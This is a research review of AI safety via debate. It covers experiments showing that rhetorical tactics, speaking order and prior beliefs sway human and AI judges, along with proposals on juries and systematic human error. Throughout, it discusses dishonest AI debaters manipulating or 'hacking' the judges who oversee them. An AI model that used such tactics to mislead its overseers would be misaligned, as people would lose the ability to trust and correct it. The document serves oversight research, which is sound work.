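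Rhetoric can sway human judges even when an opponent gets to speak. In one experiment, it moved verdicts about 9 points toward whichever side used it. But it helped true accusations about as much as false ones, and in other experiments debate made people more accurate, including people who started out wrong. None of these studies tested debates in which developers had optimized both debaters to persuade people, as training would.

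### Four tactics in a detective story

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, but a colonel with large coat pockets is also a tempting suspect. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story found most suspicious. Both debaters could read the whole story and were told not to invent facts. Each spoke three times, and the judges saw only the debate.

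For each story, the researchers generated one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical tactic. Half of those versions gave the tactic to the culprit's accuser and half to the other side. That made 68 debates, and each of 369 participants judged one. This is how far each tactic moved verdicts toward the side that used it:

| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift | 95% interval |
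|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added a second reason, with facts and explanation | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Measured all later evidence against a fact from its opening | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or technical terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
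| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant. About 75 people judged each tactic, too few to show that any one of them works or that one works better than another.

The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it used a tactic and 49.7% when its opponent did, and the combined figure is half of that 17.2-point difference. In the plain debates, the side that spoke first won 70.8%, so the tactics appear to have helped only the side that spoke second. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so chance could explain that pattern.

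The published totals also show what happened to the truth:

| Who used a tactic | Judges who picked the culprit | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 51% | 3 points |
| The culprit's accuser | about 60% | about 20 points |
| The innocent suspect's accuser | about 43% | about −14 points |

Truth had almost no advantage to begin with. Judges of the plain debates did no better than guessing, partly because the researchers had chosen a plausible decoy for each story. So the experiment shows that presentation can decide a case that judges find evenly balanced, but not how well a strong case would hold up.

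If the tactics change the odds by the same factor in every debate, as Liu and colleagues' statistical model assumes, that factor is roughly 1.44. An honest side that normally wins 80% of debates would then win about 74% if only its opponent used a tactic and about 85% if only the honest side did. In the first case, the truth advantage would fall from 60 points to 47, a serious loss that still leaves truth well ahead.

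Speaking order may matter more than any of these tactics. In the plain debates, judges picked the culprit 75% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking first. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. Running every story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

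### What the opponent could not do

When the researchers gave one side a tactic, they rewrote that side's speeches and left the other side's exactly as they were in the plain debate. This isolates the effect of the tactic, but it removes the chance to rebut, which debate is supposed to add. An honest debater whose claim was distorted, for example, had no chance to say so. The 8.6 points therefore measure how far rhetoric moves a judge when nobody points it out.

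Pointing out a tactic to judges might help them resist it. Judges who correctly named the side using a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and judges who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased. Only 30% of judges named the right side, and judges reported biased arguments almost as often in plain debates (49%) as in debates that contained a tactic (55%).

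Judges who spotted the tactic were no better at finding the culprit than those who didn't (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the true side used the tactic half the time, so a judge who marks down slick arguments will also mark down true ones.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before any person saw them. Six AI models judged each version, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved toward the side using the tactic and none moved away, otherwise regenerating it. The result therefore applies to tactics that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. But this selection is very light compared with training. A developer who rewarded debaters for thousands of wins could end up with much stronger tactics, and if tactics that fool models also tend to fool people, training against an AI judge could accidentally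 teach debaters to fool people.

The verbosity tactic produced the largest shift in the table, but that shift may partly be people responding to evidence. The tactic added a second relevant reason drawn from the story, and a sensible judge should give some weight to an extra reason.

Concrete evidence did seem to help judges in the necklace story. Among participants who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence such as the heel marks were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. But across all the stories, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the debater using a tactic 69% of the time, slightly more often than other judges did.

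### Would the effect cancel if both sides used the same tactics?

None of the 68 debates had both sides using a tactic, so Liu and colleagues' data can't directly show what happens when both do. In their statistical model, the two tactics' effects would cancel exactly, since one multiplies the odds by 1.44 and the other divides them by 1.44, and the verdict would again depend on the evidence.

Real tactics may not help both sides equally. Adding more reasons should favor the true side, which usually has more good reasons to add. Fallacies should favor the false side, which has fewer sound arguments to give up by using them. A developer may also want an honest debater to avoid misrepresenting its opponent, in which case only the dishonest debater will use that tactic.

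Even if both sides have the same tactics, one will often use them better than the other in a particular debate. Here is an invented example in which the evidence alone gives the honest side an 80% chance of winning, or odds of 4 to 1. In each debate, one side or the other happens to find the better rhetoric, with equal probability:

| Strength of the better rhetoric | Honest side has it | Dishonest side has it | Average |
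|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the odds by 1.44 | 85% | 74% | 79% |
| Multiplies the odds by 4 | 94% | 50% | 72% |
| Multiplies the odds by 16 | 98% | 20% | 59% |

Rhetoric as strong as Liu and colleagues measured would nearly cancel out between the two sides, but much stronger rhetoric would outweigh the evidence, even though it favors neither side on average. So whether training strengthens rhetorical tactics faster than the use of evidence matters more than whether those tactics are neutral.

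### Judges who start out with a view

People's existing beliefs also give an advantage to false claims that fit them. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical of those views. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after reading a debate or talking to a consultant. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and had sources to cite. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

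| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. The researchers say mainstream judges benefited most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is the final accuracy gap between debate and consultancy. About half of it comes from consultancy making those judges less accurate than they were at the start. The gap for skeptical judges was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. The published version of the study also covers climate claims, and reports that people did 4 to 10 points better with debate than with consultancy across the two subjects.

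The changes of mind among mainstream judges show what the opponent contributed:

| Mainstream judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong and ended right | 43% | 42% |
| Started right and ended wrong | 13% | 36% |

Consultancy corrected mistaken judges as often as debate did. Having an opponent helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from being misled. Skeptical judges changed their minds in similar ways under both methods.

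This is a limited test of prejudice because skeptical judges were only about 2 points less accurate than mainstream ones before the debates. A person's general view of COVID-19 therefore did little to predict how they would judge a specific claim. Judges who started out wrong were harder to persuade if they were confident. After a debate, a third of those with at least 70% initial confidence changed to the right answer, compared with about 60% of those with low initial confidence.

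Carro and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people have weaker views, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror-image molecules. The study had 507 participants in five conditions. In the basic debate condition, about 90 participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy produced no gain.

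The 16-point rise may overstate the benefit, however, because the debate group started unusually low. Human judges across the whole study averaged 48.5% before reading anything. Measured from that average, the gain would be about 9 points, close to the 7 that Rahman and colleagues found. Another group read a debate and then answered a question on a different aspect of the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but that change could be due to chance.

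Judges' confidence was a useful sign of accuracy in one study but not in the other. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In Liu and colleagues' detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Developers could discard uncertain verdicts if the first result held, but they would be left with mostly wrong verdicts if the second did. Good decoys may explain the difference because they give people a reason to feel sure of a wrong answer, and a dishonest debater trained to win would look for them.

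### AI judges with opinions

If AI judges behaved like people with the same beliefs, researchers could study these effects cheaply, but results so far conflict on whether they do. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. With these profiles, GPT-4o judged debates with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the participants. Letting the debaters see the judge's profile, so that they could tailor their arguments, did not lower accuracy, which was 77.3% when they couldn't see it.

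Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each subject. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's answers followed the assigned belief more closely, with accuracy rising from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and falling from 13% to 8% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. With no assigned belief, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48% accuracy after debates.

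Carro and colleagues prompted the judges to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons. The researchers suspect that some judges were trying to reconcile the two instructions. Telling a judge to hold a view is a poor imitation of real belief, so judges prompted this way can't yet stand in for people in a study of prejudice.

### Errors that debaters can seek out

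Taking the majority answer of several people corrects random errors, but if most people make the same error, asking more of them makes things worse. These are the chances that a majority is right when the judges decide independently:

| Each judge is right | 3 judges | 7 judges | 15 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 71% | 79% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 29% | 21% |

Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial answer in a 2025 UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Suppose Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace up to that share of the human answers with whatever he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument didn't depend on people being right about any particular question. This resembles the requirement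 for a stable argument in prover-estimator debate and has the same drawback, since a true argument that depends on one human judgment will lose.

A copy of Bob made at the start of the debate would choose which answers to replace, so that Bob couldn't decide case by case which ones suit him. The developer would test the copy on sample questions to make sure it didn't replace too many.

Irving points out the main weakness, which is that the share of questions people answer correctly depends on which questions are asked. Even if people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, trained debaters could steer every debate toward the other 1%, and the judges would then be wrong nearly every time. A developer can see which questions the trained debaters end up asking, but would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

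One reader asked how anyone could measure people's error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare with, or that a developer could keep increasing Bob's allowance until debate stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. The second method finds what the system can tolerate but doesn't measure how often people are wrong. Another reader worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the disputed claim, since the questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny share of all possible questions.

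### Would a jury help?

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, the three suggest diverse juries as a remedy and predict that larger juries won't help if their members share a bias.

Diversity matters because a tactic has to work on most of the jury. Suppose seven judges are each right 60% of the time, so their majority is right 71% of the time. A new tactic lowers the accuracy of anyone who falls for it to 45%. If all seven fall for it, the majority is right only 39% of the time, less often than any one of them. If only two do, the majority is still right 62% of the time.

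There is little evidence from people. Carro and colleagues regrouped their participants' individual verdicts into juries, and the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when confident votes counted for more. These are the best results in the study, but individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so voting added about a point and weighting by confidence added about three more. Accuracy was 63% before people discussed the debate among themselves and 62% after. The researchers didn't compare diverse human juries with uniform ones.

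They did make that comparison for AI judges, and it gives some reason to worry about uniform juries. They put together panels in which some judges held a true belief about the subject and others a false one, and let them argue after reading the debate. Judges who found themselves in the minority often gave way. In panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges were more likely to give way when they were right:

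| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of copies, minority judges with the right answer had reported slightly more confidence than those with the wrong one, so lower confidence doesn't seem to explain why judges gave up the right answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false positions may have been more persuasive, or that the models held more firmly to the false beliefs they had received. The difference was not statistically significant in the comparison that took confidence into account, and the reversal in mixed panels was significant only with seven judges.

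Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in the mixed seven-judge panels, while accuracy in the uniform panels fell from 51% to 48%. The mixed panels used several models and also gave each judge a different personal background, so it isn't clear which of these helped. The judges were also AI models told what beliefs to hold, so the results may not apply to a jury of people.

A jury would face a harder test if debaters trained against it, because training would reward whatever persuades most of the members at once. A diverse jury would then protect the truth only against tactics that work on some kinds of people and not others. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters, who argued for assigned statements, show how juries perform on average, not in the worst case.

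### What would settle the question

The decisive experiment would use human judges and debaters optimized to persuade them. Researchers could collect several thousand human verdicts, train a scoring model to predict them, and use that model to choose the debaters' speeches by best-of-N sampling. New participants would then judge four kinds of debate, in which the model chose speeches for neither side, both sides, only the honest side, or only the dishonest side. Debaters would need to see and answer their opponents' actual speeches, which Liu and colleagues' debaters couldn't do.

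The most important comparison is between debates where both sides are selected for persuasiveness and debates where neither is. If judges became more accurate as this selection grew stronger on both sides, the trend that Khan and colleagues found with AI judges would hold for people. If judges became less accurate, the rhetoric on both sides would be obscuring the evidence, even though both sides had equal access to it. The experiment should use questions that the honest side normally wins comfortably, because otherwise there would be no advantage to lose, and it should run every question in both speaking orders.

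The experiment would have to be larger than those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,100 verdicts for each kind of debate, compared with 369 in Liu and colleagues' whole study. At that study's rates, this would cost a little over $5,000 for each kind of debate, not counting the verdicts needed to train the scoring model. Researchers could show the same debates to individual judges, uniform juries and diverse juries, then optimize the debaters again, this time against the diverse juries.
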